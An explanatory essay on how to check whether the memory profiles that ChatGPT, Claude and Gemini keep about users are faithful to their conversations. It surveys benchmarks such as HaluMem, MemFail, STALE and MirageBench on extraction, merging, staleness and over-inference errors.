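# Checking whether assistant memory profiles of users are faithful to the conversations behind them

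## What a memory profile is and what it means for one to be faithful

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini keep notes about their users. The software behind the assistant writes down facts and preferences from a user's conversations (that she teaches English, say, or doesn't own a car) and supplies them to the language model in later conversations, so that the user doesn't have to repeat them. Everything an assistant has stored about a user for this purpose is that user's *memory profile*. It may be a set of separate notes or one running summary. Each note, or each sentence of a summary, is an *entry*. An entry can contain several facts, so the unit to check is the *claim*, the smallest statement about the user that someone can check by itself.

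A profile is *faithful* if the conversations and other material behind it support its claims. A language model writes most entries, usually without human review, and an entry can affect answers for months. Checking a profile against its sources is difficult, partly because companies build profiles in different ways, and partly because the person checking rarely has the whole profile or all of its source material.

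### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini build profiles

A language model by itself retains nothing between chats. It works from its *context*, the text it receives before and during a conversation. Every memory feature is therefore software that writes text about the user, stores it, and later adds some of it to the context.

The first version of ChatGPT's memory stored short items called *saved memories*, which the model wrote down during a conversation, mostly after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* announced a test with a small share of users in February 2024, and the full launch followed in April. In one of the announcement's examples, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for a birthday card. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post on how the feature developed,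 compares using this version to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The memories also tended to go out of date.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which goes through past chats and compiles what looks useful without being asked. Paying users got it first, and free users got a lighter version in June 2025 that drew only on recent conversations. Saved memories remained alongside it until June 2026, when OpenAI released a system that builds on dreaming and keeps updating what it has stored about the user. For example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Users can read a memory summary and type corrections into it. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions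 typed by the user), files, and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Some users can still switch back to the old list of saved memories.

A saved memory can usually be checked against one moment in one chat, but a sentence in a synthesised summary may rest on dozens of chats. That sentence may also change by next week, so a check applies only to the version from a particular date.

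Anthropic made the opposite change. Claude's older memory, which remains on Enterprise plans, is a synthesis of the user's chats that the system refreshes every 24 hours. In August 2026 Anthropic moved other users to separate topics, which Claude writes during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, describes these topics as short files that the user can open, edit or delete one by one. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next conversation already uses the new date. Each Claude project, a separate workspace for related chats, has its own memory, so one person's profile can be split across several places.

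Gemini's memory has several layers. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes the simplest, which holds items the user types into a settings page or asks Gemini to remember, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes". Recall of past chats reached paying subscribers in February 2025, and a year later 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google had begun to extend it to free users outside Europe. In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on other Google products if the user connects them. Google lists Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history and saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping among the possible sources.

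Gemini 3 could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words), but a person's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude, according to *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's technical description (Venkatachary, 2026). So when a question comes in, the model searches for relevant pieces and the system puts a selection of them into the context.

Until recently, Gemini users had little way to inspect any of this. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page That Lets Users See, Edit & Delete* (2026) describes earlier complaints on Google's developer forum that users could not edit or delete individual saved memories. In November 2026, Google began rolling out a page called Memory summary. The page sorts personal details into categories such as background, relationships and work, and includes a history of changes (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory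 summary to let you see and edit*). Google officially offers it to adult subscribers in the United States who use Gemini in English, though Keverenge also found it working in a browser on a free account outside the country.

### What reaches the model and what the user can read

*I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) shows what ChatGPT printed, before OpenAI offered a readable summary, when asked for the complete and verbatim text under four headings in its hidden context. Three headings covered response preferences, past topics and "helpful user insights". One entry placed Willison, a software developer, in Half Moon Bay, California, and recorded that the town had come up repeatedly between June and October 2024, in chats about local elections, restaurants and pelicans. The fourth heading held metadata that could not have come from the chats. It gave the age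 of the account (237 weeks), the average message length, the device, and the share of recent messages that counted as good (25%) or bad (7%) "interaction quality".

An investigation by Johann Rehberger suggested that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary and inserted it at the start of every new chat, a cruder method than searching old chats when needed, which was Willison's first guess. This evidence is limited because a model can make mistakes when copying out its own context, and OpenAI has since replaced the system that Willison examined. But it shows that the stored text about a user can be much longer, and odder, than the list of saved memories that the settings page displayed at the time.

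The 2026 memory summary closes part of that gap, but OpenAI states on its help page that the summary does not include everything. It may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that are not shown individually. ChatGPT also looks for further context when that seems likely to improve a reply, so a reply can rely on a detail that is not in the summary. Checking every sentence of the summary therefore covers only part of the profile.

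Claude's Topics list should be easier to audit, since Anthropic states that it contains everything Claude remembers. But on paid plans, Claude can also search old chats directly. The search appears in the conversation as a tool call, a visible request from the model to another program, and it may find information that was never on the list. Davies (2026), in *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary*, calls Gemini's new page a "snapshot view" of what Gemini has retained from conversations. Asking Gemini directly may not reveal the rest. Venkatachary warns that the answer may be incomplete because the search can miss relevant information.

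The material behind a profile is just as hard to see in full. The *full history* is everything the assistant could have drawn on when it wrote the profile, including files, connected apps and chats the user has since deleted. The *sample* is the part of the full history that the checker has. A user who exports the surviving chats has a decent sample, but it lacks the emails, the files and the kind of account data that Willison found. Whether a profile is faithful depends on the full history, but any actual check compares the profile with a sample. Most of the difficulties in checking profiles come from this mismatch.

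### Faithful, true, current, useful

A user who complains that an assistant "got me wrong" could mean several things, and it helps to pull them apart. For any claim in a profile one can ask:

- Is it *faithful*? That is, does the full history support it?
- Is it *true*? Did it fit the actual person when the assistant wrote it down?
- Is it *current*? A claim that once had support, but that later conversations or the passage of time have overtaken, is a *stale claim*.
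- Is it *useful*? Does it improve the answer in which the assistant uses it?

These come apart in every combination.

A profile entry can be faithful to the evidence behind it and still be false. Suppose a user pretends to be a doctor, hoping for a franker answer about drug doses. The entry "user is a doctor" is false, but it is faithful to everything the assistant had. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes a parent with hundreds of photos from a golf course, from which Gemini might conclude that the parent loves golf. The parent actually goes there out of love for their son. If the parent also happened to love golf, the entry "loves golf" would be true but still unfaithful, because the photos support little more than "is often at a golf course".

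A claim in a memory profile can be faithful to the conversation but out of date. In an example from OpenAI, a user writes "I'm in Singapore" and asks for a dinner recommendation. After the trip, the user asks for take-out at home, and ChatGPT suggests places that are open in Singapore. The user's own words directly support the claim that they are in Singapore, but it is no longer true.

A claim can also be true when the assistant writes it but later become outdated. Venkatachary describes an assistant that suggests an anniversary dinner with a partner whom the user has since left. The calendar alone can give reason to doubt an old entry about a trip, but searching the conversation history cannot reveal a separation that the user never mentioned.

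A claim can be faithful but not useful. For example, Willison uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The resulting picture had a large "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. Willison did live there and had said so many times, but hadn't asked for the sign.

A false claim in a profile can still be useful. Venkatachary lists an error in which a user buys heavy metal concert tickets as a birthday present for a brother, and Gemini wrongly infers that the user is a metal fan. That claim might well lead to a good suggestion when the brother's next birthday comes round. The example is a bit contrived, but it shows that a user's satisfaction with the answers is weak evidence that the profile is accurate.

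Finally, a stale claim can be useful. Anthropic gives a company's old name as an example of something a user would want to correct in one of Claude's memory files. Correcting it is usually right, but a user searching for a contract from before the name change would need the old name to find it.

Of these four properties, only faithfulness depends solely on the records. Truth depends on facts about the person that the records may not contain, and usefulness varies with the request. The distinction matters when reading companies' reports on their own systems. OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory on whether it carries useful context forward, follows preferences and constraints, and stays current. These criteria mostly concern usefulness and currency. A system could do well on all three and still store a fair number of claims that nothing in the history supports, if those claims rarely came up in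 the tests.

### An invented example: Dana

One made-up profile can carry most of the problems. It has a single entry:

> Dana is a vegetarian nurse in Leeds who is training for a marathon and cares for her diabetic father.

The sentence is fluent and specific, and it looks like something a person would have told an assistant. It contains at least five claims. Here is what the available chats contain about each.

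| Claim | What the chats contain |
|---|---|
| Dana is a vegetarian | One request for a vegetarian dinner for a guest |
| Dana is a nurse | The words "my ward shift" |
| Dana lives in Leeds | A request to look up trains from Leeds |
| Dana is training for a marathon | A request for a marathon plan, and a later message reporting an injury |
| Dana cares for her diabetic father | Nothing |

The vegetarian claim is the clearest failure. Dana asked about one meal for somebody else and never said she was vegetarian. OpenAI uses "I'm vegetarian" as its standard example of a preference that ChatGPT should respect from then on, which makes sense when the user has said it. *Over-inference* is claiming more about a user than the evidence supports, and *overgeneralisation* is the kind of over-inference that turns a single request, mood or occasion into a lasting trait.

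The job and the city are harder to judge. Someone who works ward shifts could be a nurse, a doctor, a porter or a student on placement. People mostly look up trains from where they live, though they might also be checking the train home from a weekend away. Both guesses are reasonable and may be true of Dana, but that isn't enough to make them faithful. The marathon claim probably had good support on the day Dana asked for the plan. The injury may have made it out of date, depending on exactly what Dana reported and how long ago.

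The remaining claim, that Dana's father has diabetes, is oddly specific for something with no source, and it concerns health, where all three companies say they are careful. Anthropic says Claude does not store topics such as "your health" by default, though it isn't obvious whether that covers a parent's diabetes. In 2024 OpenAI described steps to keep ChatGPT from proactively remembering health details unless the user asks. Woodward writes that Gemini aims to avoid proactive assumptions about health. If these safeguards worked and covered relatives, the claim more likely came from something Dana asked the assistant to remember. Otherwise, it could have come from a passing remark or an email, or it could have no source.

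To check the profile, someone searches the sample for evidence on each claim. A *judge*, either a person or a language model, then labels the claim *supported*, *contradicted* or *not found*. The claim about the father is "not found", which does not by itself mean that it is unfaithful. How strongly this verdict suggests unfaithfulness depends on two probabilities. *Coverage* is the probability that the evidence for a supported claim is in the sample. *Retrieval recall* is the probability that the search finds the evidence when it is in the sample. If Dana once wrote about her father's insulin and later deleted the chat, the evidence is outside the sample and no search will find it. If the chat is still there but mentions only "Dad's sugar levels", a search for "diabetic" may miss it.

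The checker would have to guess much less if the assistant had kept *provenance*, a record of which message, file or inference each entry came from.

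## How errors enter when conversations are extracted, merged and updated

A remark in a chat becomes an entry in a memory profile in up to three steps. In *extraction*, a language model reads a stretch of conversation and writes down what seems worth keeping. In *merging*, the software compares the new entry with the stored ones and decides whether any of them concerns the same thing. In *updating*, it revises, replaces or retires an older entry that the new one has overtaken. Some systems do all of this in a single model call, but each step still has its own ways of going wrong. Here is how they might look if Dana, the invented user from Leeds, kept chatting:

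| Step | Error | What happens in the chats | What the profile contains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Invented detail | Dana mentions "my ward shift" | "Works on a children's ward" |
| Extraction | Wrong speaker | The assistant suggests a half marathon first | "Plans to run a half marathon first" |
| Extraction | Lost qualifier | Dana can't eat grapefruit during a course of tablets | "Can't eat grapefruit" |
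| Extraction | Omission | Dana mentions that she only runs in the evening | Nothing about it |
| Merging | Unresolved conflict | Dana used to run four times a week and now runs twice | Both figures, side by side |
| Merging | False merge | Dana's sister moves to York | "Lives in York", in place of Leeds |
| Updating | Stale claim | Dana injures her knee and drops the marathon | "Is training for a marathon" |

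Overgeneralisation, as with the vegetarian dinner, usually starts at extraction too.

### Extraction errors in HaluMem

Counting these errors requires knowing what the profile should have contained. Nobody knows that for a real user, so researchers invent users. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 invented users, each with a background, a job, a state of health, relationships and tastes, and a series of life events that changed some of these. Language models turned the events into long conversations with an assistant. The test has 14,948 reference memories, short statements about the users that serve as the answer key. Eight annotators checked 700 of the sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct, so the key contains some mistakes.

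The test feeds the conversations to a memory system one session at a time. After each session, GPT-4o compares the new entries with the conversation and the key. Three of the measures are:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{should}}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_j s_j}{N_{\text{extract}}}, \qquad \text{false-memory resistance} = \frac{N_{\text{miss}}}{N_D}$$

Recall is the share of reference memories that the system captured. Accuracy is the average mark $s_j$ over all $N_{\text{extract}}$ entries that the system wrote. An entry gets full marks if the sources support everything in it, half marks if they support only part of it, and no marks otherwise. The third measure uses $N_D$ distractors, which are false statements that the assistant makes and the user doesn't comment on. $N_{\text{miss}}$ is the number of distractors that the system correctly left out.

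Chen and colleagues tested software that developers can add to an assistant to give it a memory. These are the results, in percent, for the version of the test with about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user:

| System | Recall | Accuracy | Target precision | False-memory resistance | Updates correct | Updates wrong | Updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 0.45 | 74.0 |
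| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 92.2 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 0.55 | 94.3 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 86.3 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 0.42 | 37.5 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 90.3 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 1.15 | 82.5 |
| Zep | – | – | – | – | 47.3 | 0.42 | 52.3 |

Zep has no extraction scores because its interface could not return all the entries from a given session. No system reached 62% accuracy. A graph-based variant of Mem0 did slightly better than the standard version.

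Mem0's entries score 61% on accuracy but 86% on target precision because the two columns cover different sets of entries. According to the judge's instructions, which the paper prints in an appendix, accuracy covers every entry. Target precision covers only entries whose every detail belongs to a category that also occurs in the answer key, such as "job" or "food preference", whether or not the value is right. If the key lists a different job for Dana, the entry "Dana is a doctor" counts towards target precision and scores zero. An entry about her favourite colour, which the key doesn't mention, counts only towards accuracy.

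For Mem0, 10,556 of 16,291 entries fell inside the key's categories. The two percentages imply an average of about 14% for the other 5,735. So the system was fairly reliable on the subjects the test's designers thought worth remembering, and very unreliable on everything else it recorded. Some of the low marks may be unfair, because the judge's instructions refer to one dialogue and its reference memories. An entry that correctly combined that session with an earlier one could therefore look unsupported. Still, accuracy is the more relevant figure for checking a profile, since the profile also contains the entries outside the key's categories.

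A system can also look careful just because it writes little. Memobase resisted the most distractors but captured the fewest real facts. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) reports a more extreme case on the same test: AtomMem, which had the highest extraction accuracy in the comparison but missed most of the useful memories. When Chen and colleagues padded each user's history to a million tokens with irrelevant trivia and maths questions, Mem0's recall dropped to 3.2%, while MemOS's recall rose to 81.9% but its accuracy fell to 43.8%.

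Six of the nine HaluMem authors work at MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS, and MemOS led on recall and updating. That's a reason for some caution, though MemOS was also the worst in the same table at resisting the assistant's false statements. The figures are also already out of date. *MemReader* (2026) reports 96.6% recall and 5.1% missed updates for one of its models, and 95.7% extraction accuracy for a smaller one. But *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) reports only 72.0% accuracy, with 41.4% of updates missed.

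### Wrong speakers and lost qualifiers

The distractors in HaluMem test one way that somebody else's statement can be stored as a fact about the user. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the assistant says it remembers that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks the assistant and names the friends as Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark. An assistant's mistake can therefore enter the user's profile even when the user's next message contains the right name.

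Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the wrong-speaker error more directly in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They made 350 pairs of histories from 50 customer-service conversations. In one history of each pair, the user states something, such as where they live or what they have decided. In the other, the same statement comes only from the assistant, a third party or a software tool, and the user never adopts it. A faithful system may record the second kind of statement, but it has to keep the source ("the assistant suggested…").

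Zhan and colleagues combined seven sets of instructions for writing memories with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the system at least sometimes recorded another source's statement as if it were the user's own fact, preference or decision. This happened in 17.8% of cases on average. The systems stored the statement in any form in only 26.0% of cases, so when they did store it, they lost the source about two times in three. The one combination that never made this error stored none of the 350 statements.

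The models can often keep track of who said something when asked. When the researchers forced them to record the statement in question, the error rate was 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve who said it and whether the user had endorsed it cut the rate to 9.9%. Details about a relative or a fictional character can also be recorded as the user's own. If a user asks for help with a first-person short story, its sentences look exactly like self-description, and only the surrounding request shows that they are fiction.

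A lost qualifier is harder to catch, because what remains is often true. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts", which a system shortens to "allergic to peanuts". The conversation fully supports the shorter version, so a judge who checks only whether the evidence supports each entry, as HaluMem's accuracy measure does, would give it full marks.

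MemFail therefore tests whether memory systems keep the qualifiers. In one of its five datasets, each item describes a person or pet with an odd habit that depends on a condition. For example, Thorne builds miniature clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The system reads this in a short essay and later has to say whether Thorne will start building one when his motivation is about 5. One system stored that he builds automatons and keeps a motivation chart, but not the threshold, and the model answered that he might tinker a bit. In the hard version of the dataset, the habit, the condition and the link between them are in three different sentences. All four tested systems (Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem) lost critical details on this version.

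A language model labels each wrong answer with the first point of failure: the store contains nothing about the fact, the stored version lacks the critical detail, the search missed a good entry, or the answering model misused one. Its labels matched human ones in 98.4% of 364 cases. Giving the memory systems a stronger internal model generally didn't raise their scores. Storing every conversation word for word necessarily kept the qualifiers that had been lost, but it made scattered facts harder to find.

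### Omission

Extractors also leave things out, and longer inputs can make this worse. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) reports that when given larger stretches of dialogue, the extractor either dropped minor facts or packed several facts into one entry, although its instructions forbade this. Combining facts matters for checking because an entry with several facts can be partly right.

An assistant can serve a user well even when its profile of them is incomplete. In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 users with 31 hidden characteristics each, including skills, past experiences and preferences about how an assistant should help. Each user asked for help with tasks that didn't name these characteristics but gave them a chance to come up. Afterwards, a language model tried to reconstruct the characteristics from the stored memory alone, and another model scored the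 result from 0 to 1.

The assistants completed about 99.9% of the tasks, and an assistant with no memory did just as well. The reconstructions were much weaker, with Mem0, A-Mem and a plain store of every message scoring 0.61 to 0.62 when the reader could see the whole store, and 0.47 to 0.54 when it got only the five entries that the system's own search returned. Preferences about assistance were the easiest to reconstruct (around 0.77 with the whole store), and single past events were the hardest (0.42 to 0.45). A past event counted in full only if the memory also kept what it had led to, but systems often kept only the event.

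Extraction accounts for only some of these failures. For Mem0, Ma and colleagues classify 494 of the 1,550 characteristics as lost after the user had disclosed them. But the store that kept every message has 481 in the same category, even though it had lost nothing. Most of those failures must come from the difficulty of recognising a trait in scattered remarks, which would be hard for any reader of the transcript. When people audited 30 such cases, they confirmed in 22 that the user had disclosed the characteristic. The test also misses invented characteristics, because it scores only the 31 known ones and ignores whatever else is in the store.

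### Merging

Once an entry exists, the system has to work out what it is about. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) studied this step with a system that gives each changeable fact a key, such as "Alex, time of the standup meeting". A new fact with the same key retires the old one.

With correct keys, none of 1,200 test prompts contained an outdated value. When the system ignored the keys, 70.3% contained one, usually next to the current value. The researchers also deliberately introduced mistakes. A *missed merge* gives two versions of one fact different keys, so both stay active. When 20% of merges were missed, 37.0% of prompts contained an outdated value. A *false merge* gives two different facts the same key, so the newer one replaces the other. At a 20% rate of false merges, the current value had been lost for 22.5% of queries.

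False merges seem worse than missed ones for anyone checking a profile, because the single entry they leave looks normal, whereas a reader can notice the two conflicting entries left by a missed merge. False merges also explain an odd result in the same study. Four language models were better than a simple rule-based program at recognising when two messages concerned the same fact, catching over 98% of cases, but they left the memory in a worse state because they occasionally merged facts that should have stayed separate. That test used a known set of possible keys. On more open-ended conversations without one, no method matched more than 6.2% of revisions to the fact they revised.

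Garg and colleagues looked for a milder version of the false merge, in which a system treats compatible preferences as contradictory. For example, if a user says they like pizza and later says they like ramen, the system might overwrite the first preference with the second. They gave the systems two to five preferences from one category, in separate conversations, and asked a question that required all of them. The systems often failed, mostly because the search didn't return every preference. Overwriting, which the test was partly designed to catch, was uncommon.

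### Updating

The last columns of the HaluMem table give correct, wrong and missed updates as shares of the updates that should have happened, so a system that attempts few updates can have a low error rate even if many of those it makes are wrong. Every system got fewer than 2% of updates wrong, but Memobase missed 94.3%, got 5.2% right and 0.55% wrong, which means almost one in ten of the updates it made was wrong. For MemOS the same calculation gives less than one in a hundred. The two systems have nearly equal error rates in the table, but their error rates among updates made differ by a factor of more than ten.

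Chen and colleagues trace most missed updates back to extraction, because a system that never stored the old fact has nothing to revise. A missed update leaves a stale claim in the profile only if the system stored the old fact, and otherwise leaves a gap, so Mem0's 74% of missed updates is not a count of stale claims.

Outdated entries pile up over time. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, built a test called Memora, which simulates ten professionals over a week, a month or a quarter. In the quarterly version, each user's record goes through about 1,171 changes on average, and 37% of these are updates or deletions. Most tests only check whether an answer includes the right facts. Memora also subtracts points for outdated ones:

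$$\text{FAMA} = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{MPA} - \lambda\,(1 - \text{FAA})\bigr), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}}}$$

MPA is the share of required facts the answer includes, FAA is the share of outdated facts it avoids, and the two $N$s count the facts of each kind. If an answer should include three current facts and avoid one outdated fact, but includes all four, the ordinary score is 1 and FAMA is 0.75. Across six memory systems, the average deduction grew from 18.2 points in the weekly version to 29.5 in the quarterly one, out of a possible 300. Of 25 bad recommendations the researchers examined by hand, 16 came from outdated memory. In one of these, the assistant suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

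Like HaluMem, MemFail and MemAudit, Memora uses conversations that language models wrote for invented people. Uddin and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the difficulty, because real users contradict themselves and often don't announce changes. But real users also spend whole conversations on spreadsheets and reveal nothing about themselves, whereas a HaluMem session of about 22 turns contains some eleven facts to remember, and its users say things like "my health has worsened to 'Poor'". Deng and Sinchaisri deliberately revised 80% of the facts in their test, and the gap between the versions with and without keys narrowed when they reweighted the results for a memory in which 70% of facts never change. Error rates in practice could therefore be higher or lower than in these tests. The tests also cover add-on memory software rather than the profiles that ChatGPT, Claude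 or Gemini write. The kinds of error probably carry over to real use better than the rates do.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests unannounced changes with 400 scenarios in which a later message undermines an earlier fact without mentioning it. Sometimes both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the harder scenarios, a change in one attribute affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg playing basketball and never mentions the commute. Dana's marathon plan and her injury would fit this second type.

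Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each scenario. In one they asked directly whether the old fact still held, in another they assumed it did ("Since the user rides a bike every day…"), and the third was an ordinary request whose answer depended on the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026 and the best of those tested, was given the conversation history and scored 55.2% overall. On direct questions, it was right in 92% of the same-attribute scenarios and 69% of the knock-on ones. On questions that assumed the old fact was still true, it was right in 30% and 14%.

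Five existing memory systems scored between 5.1% and 17.8%. All five ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model that scored 8.7% without any memory system, so comparing them with Gemini would be unfair. When the new message arrived, the search in LightMem, the best of the five, found the relevant old entry in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. It had both pieces of information together but did not detect that one affected the other. A prototype by the same researchers, which decides when writing to memory whether each affected entry still holds, scored 68.0% with the same model.

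A system can also overdo this. In one scenario in *STALE*, a user who has got used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot after relentless dry heat drove it indoors. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland. That's a decent guess, but the user could be on holiday in Arizona, and a system that rewrote the profile on this evidence alone might replace an accurate claim with an over-inference.

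## When an assistant infers more than the user said

In the scorpion scenario, a system can have the right message and still conclude too much from it. Assistants have to infer some things, because people rarely describe themselves in full to a chatbot, and an assistant that stored only quotations wouldn't be much use. A checker therefore needs to know how far a claim goes beyond the user's words, and in what respect.

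### From statement to fabrication

Two of the remarks behind Dana's profile can illustrate six steps away from what a user said:

| Step | From "a vegetarian dinner for a guest" | From "my ward shift" |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Asked for a vegetarian dinner for a guest | Mentioned "my ward shift" |
| Paraphrase | Wanted a meat-free meal to serve a visitor | Works a shift on a ward |
| Reasonable inference | Has a guest who doesn't eat meat | Works in a hospital |
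| Overgeneralisation | Is a vegetarian | Has a permanent hospital job |
| Stereotype | Is into yoga | Is a nurse, since she's a woman |
| Fabrication | Gave up meat at university | Works on a children's ward |

A reasonable inference goes one step beyond what the user said, and most people would accept that step. A stereotype fills a gap with what is supposedly typical of a group, and a fabrication has no basis in the conversation.

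Where the entry "Dana is a nurse" belongs in the table depends on how the model inferred it. The guess relies partly on a fact about a group, that nurses outnumber doctors on most wards, which seems fine as long as the model relied mainly on the ward shift. If the model preferred "nurse" to "doctor" because Dana is a woman, the same entry is a stereotype. A reader can't tell from the entry's wording which of these happened.

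A claim can change in several ways as it moves down the table. It can become more lasting, as when one evening's dinner becomes a permanent diet. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for one translation and whom a model then describes as "learning French". A claim can also become broader, as when a preference that holds when a certain guest visits becomes a preference for every meal. Or it can be attributed to the wrong person, so that the guest's diet becomes Dana's. In another example from the paper, a model credits a user with five years of marketing experience that came from a fictional cover letter.

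The fourth is certainty, which can increase when a model writes a claim down. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues tested personal agents that keep their own notes and found that in 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave a user's claim more authority than the user had given it. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) attributes this kind of loss to compression, since memory software has to shorten conversations, and hedges, attributions and dates seem expendable. It cites earlier work by Kwon, in which 55% of notes drawn from conversational hearsay lost the wording that showed how well founded the claim was, compared with 7% of notes drawn from business email.

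The main problem with "nurse" is that it is too certain, and "probably a nurse" would be a fair summary of what Dana said. "Vegetarian" is wrong on all four counts, and adding "probably" doesn't help much because the evidence was about somebody else.

One way to test for such changes is to alter a single detail of a history and see whether the memory changes too. *HabitusMem* (2026) does this with 90 constructed questions. In some pairs of histories, the user buys something for themselves in one and as a gift in the other. Other pairs differ in whether a preference depends on a condition, or whether the user has since retracted it. The question and its four possible answers stay the same within each pair, so a system that stores the same entry for both histories has lost the difference.

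A reasonable inference can still be false. In one conversation from *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which draws on real chats, a user asked for a short text about how the guitarist Pat Metheny had influenced "what I have become today in music". The assistant wrote about "the musician I have become today", and the user replied that they were not a musician, just a great music lover. The user could correct this guess because it appeared in a draft, but they may never get the chance if a memory system makes the same guess in the background.

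### MirageBench

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduces MirageBench, a test of over-inference. It has 150 invented people, each with a profile of 15 attributes, but the model sees only three facts about each person, in that person's own words. One person mentions working as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, spending a weekend rock climbing, and having a cat named Pixel that knocked over a cup of coffee.

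The model then does six tasks for this user: write a dating profile, plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city, write a letter of recommendation, choose a $100 birthday gift, describe the user's home, and say what stresses the user most. Twelve models produced 143,616 claims about users in this way, or about 13 per response. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted the claims and sorted them into four classes. "Grounded" covers statements and paraphrases, and the others are "reasonable", "stereotype" and "fabricated". (A human who labelled 400 of the claims agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inferred.) The over-inference rate of a model $M$ is:

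$$\text{OI}(M) = \frac{N_{\text{stereotype}} + N_{\text{fabricated}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

The share of claims that were fabrications or stereotypes averaged 41.6%, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Fabrications (31.1%) were about three times as common as stereotypes (10.5%). On average, 25.9% of claims were grounded and about 32.5% were reasonable inferences.

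The task mattered more than the model. These are the shares in percent, pooled across all twelve models:

| Task | Over-inference | Fabricated | Stereotype | Reasonable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the home | 57.8 | 38.0 | 19.8 | 27.2 | 15.0 |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2 | 40.4 | 7.8 | 39.8 | 12.0 |
| Source of stress | 39.8 | 30.7 | 9.1 | 38.2 | 22.0 |
| Weekend itinerary | 38.7 | 28.5 | 10.2 | 35.3 | 26.0 |
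| Dating profile | 28.5 | 24.0 | 4.5 | 37.5 | 34.0 |
| Birthday gift | 27.0 | 18.3 | 8.8 | 32.9 | 40.0 |

The highest and lowest tasks differ by 31 points, more than twice the difference between the highest and lowest models. When suggesting a gift, a model can start from something the user said and choose, say, a chalk bag for climbing. None of the three facts describes the user's home, so models fell back on warm lighting, a few plants, and the modern, functional design that a software engineer supposedly likes.

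Sun and colleagues also divided the 150 people into three equal groups. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for people who fit the stereotypes of their job or background, 43.9% for neutral ones, and 37.0% for people who defy them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights. All twelve models over-inferred more for the first group than for the last. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that stereotypes drive part of the over-inference, which is plausible. But the judge saw the full profiles and the models did not, so the gap must come from the three revealed facts or from the judge. The facts revealed about people who defy stereotypes may have been more informative.

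### Invention on request

Sun and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that nearly half of what a personalised model "knows" about its users was never communicated, because the tasks require the model to invent details. The prompt for the home task is "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like", and the general instructions tell the model to be specific and personalised. A user who gives that prompt is asking for a guess, so a guess in reply doesn't mislead them about what the assistant knows.

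The judge also does not count the request itself as evidence. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary and the response mentions that they are planning a weekend trip, the claim counts as fabricated, because none of the three facts is about travel. In a real conversation, the request would be part of the history that supports the claim. Sun and colleagues accept that their rate is an upper bound for tasks of this kind. Hedged claims such as "your apartment probably has a modern, functional design" still count as stereotypes.

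The scale is too lenient in that it has no class for overgeneralisation. It counts "The user enjoys rock climbing" as grounded based on one weekend, and "might be a night owl" as reasonable after one night of watching anime. Neither inference is outrageous, but treating a single occasion as a trait was the most common problem Zhang and colleagues found among doubtful claims from mostly real conversations.

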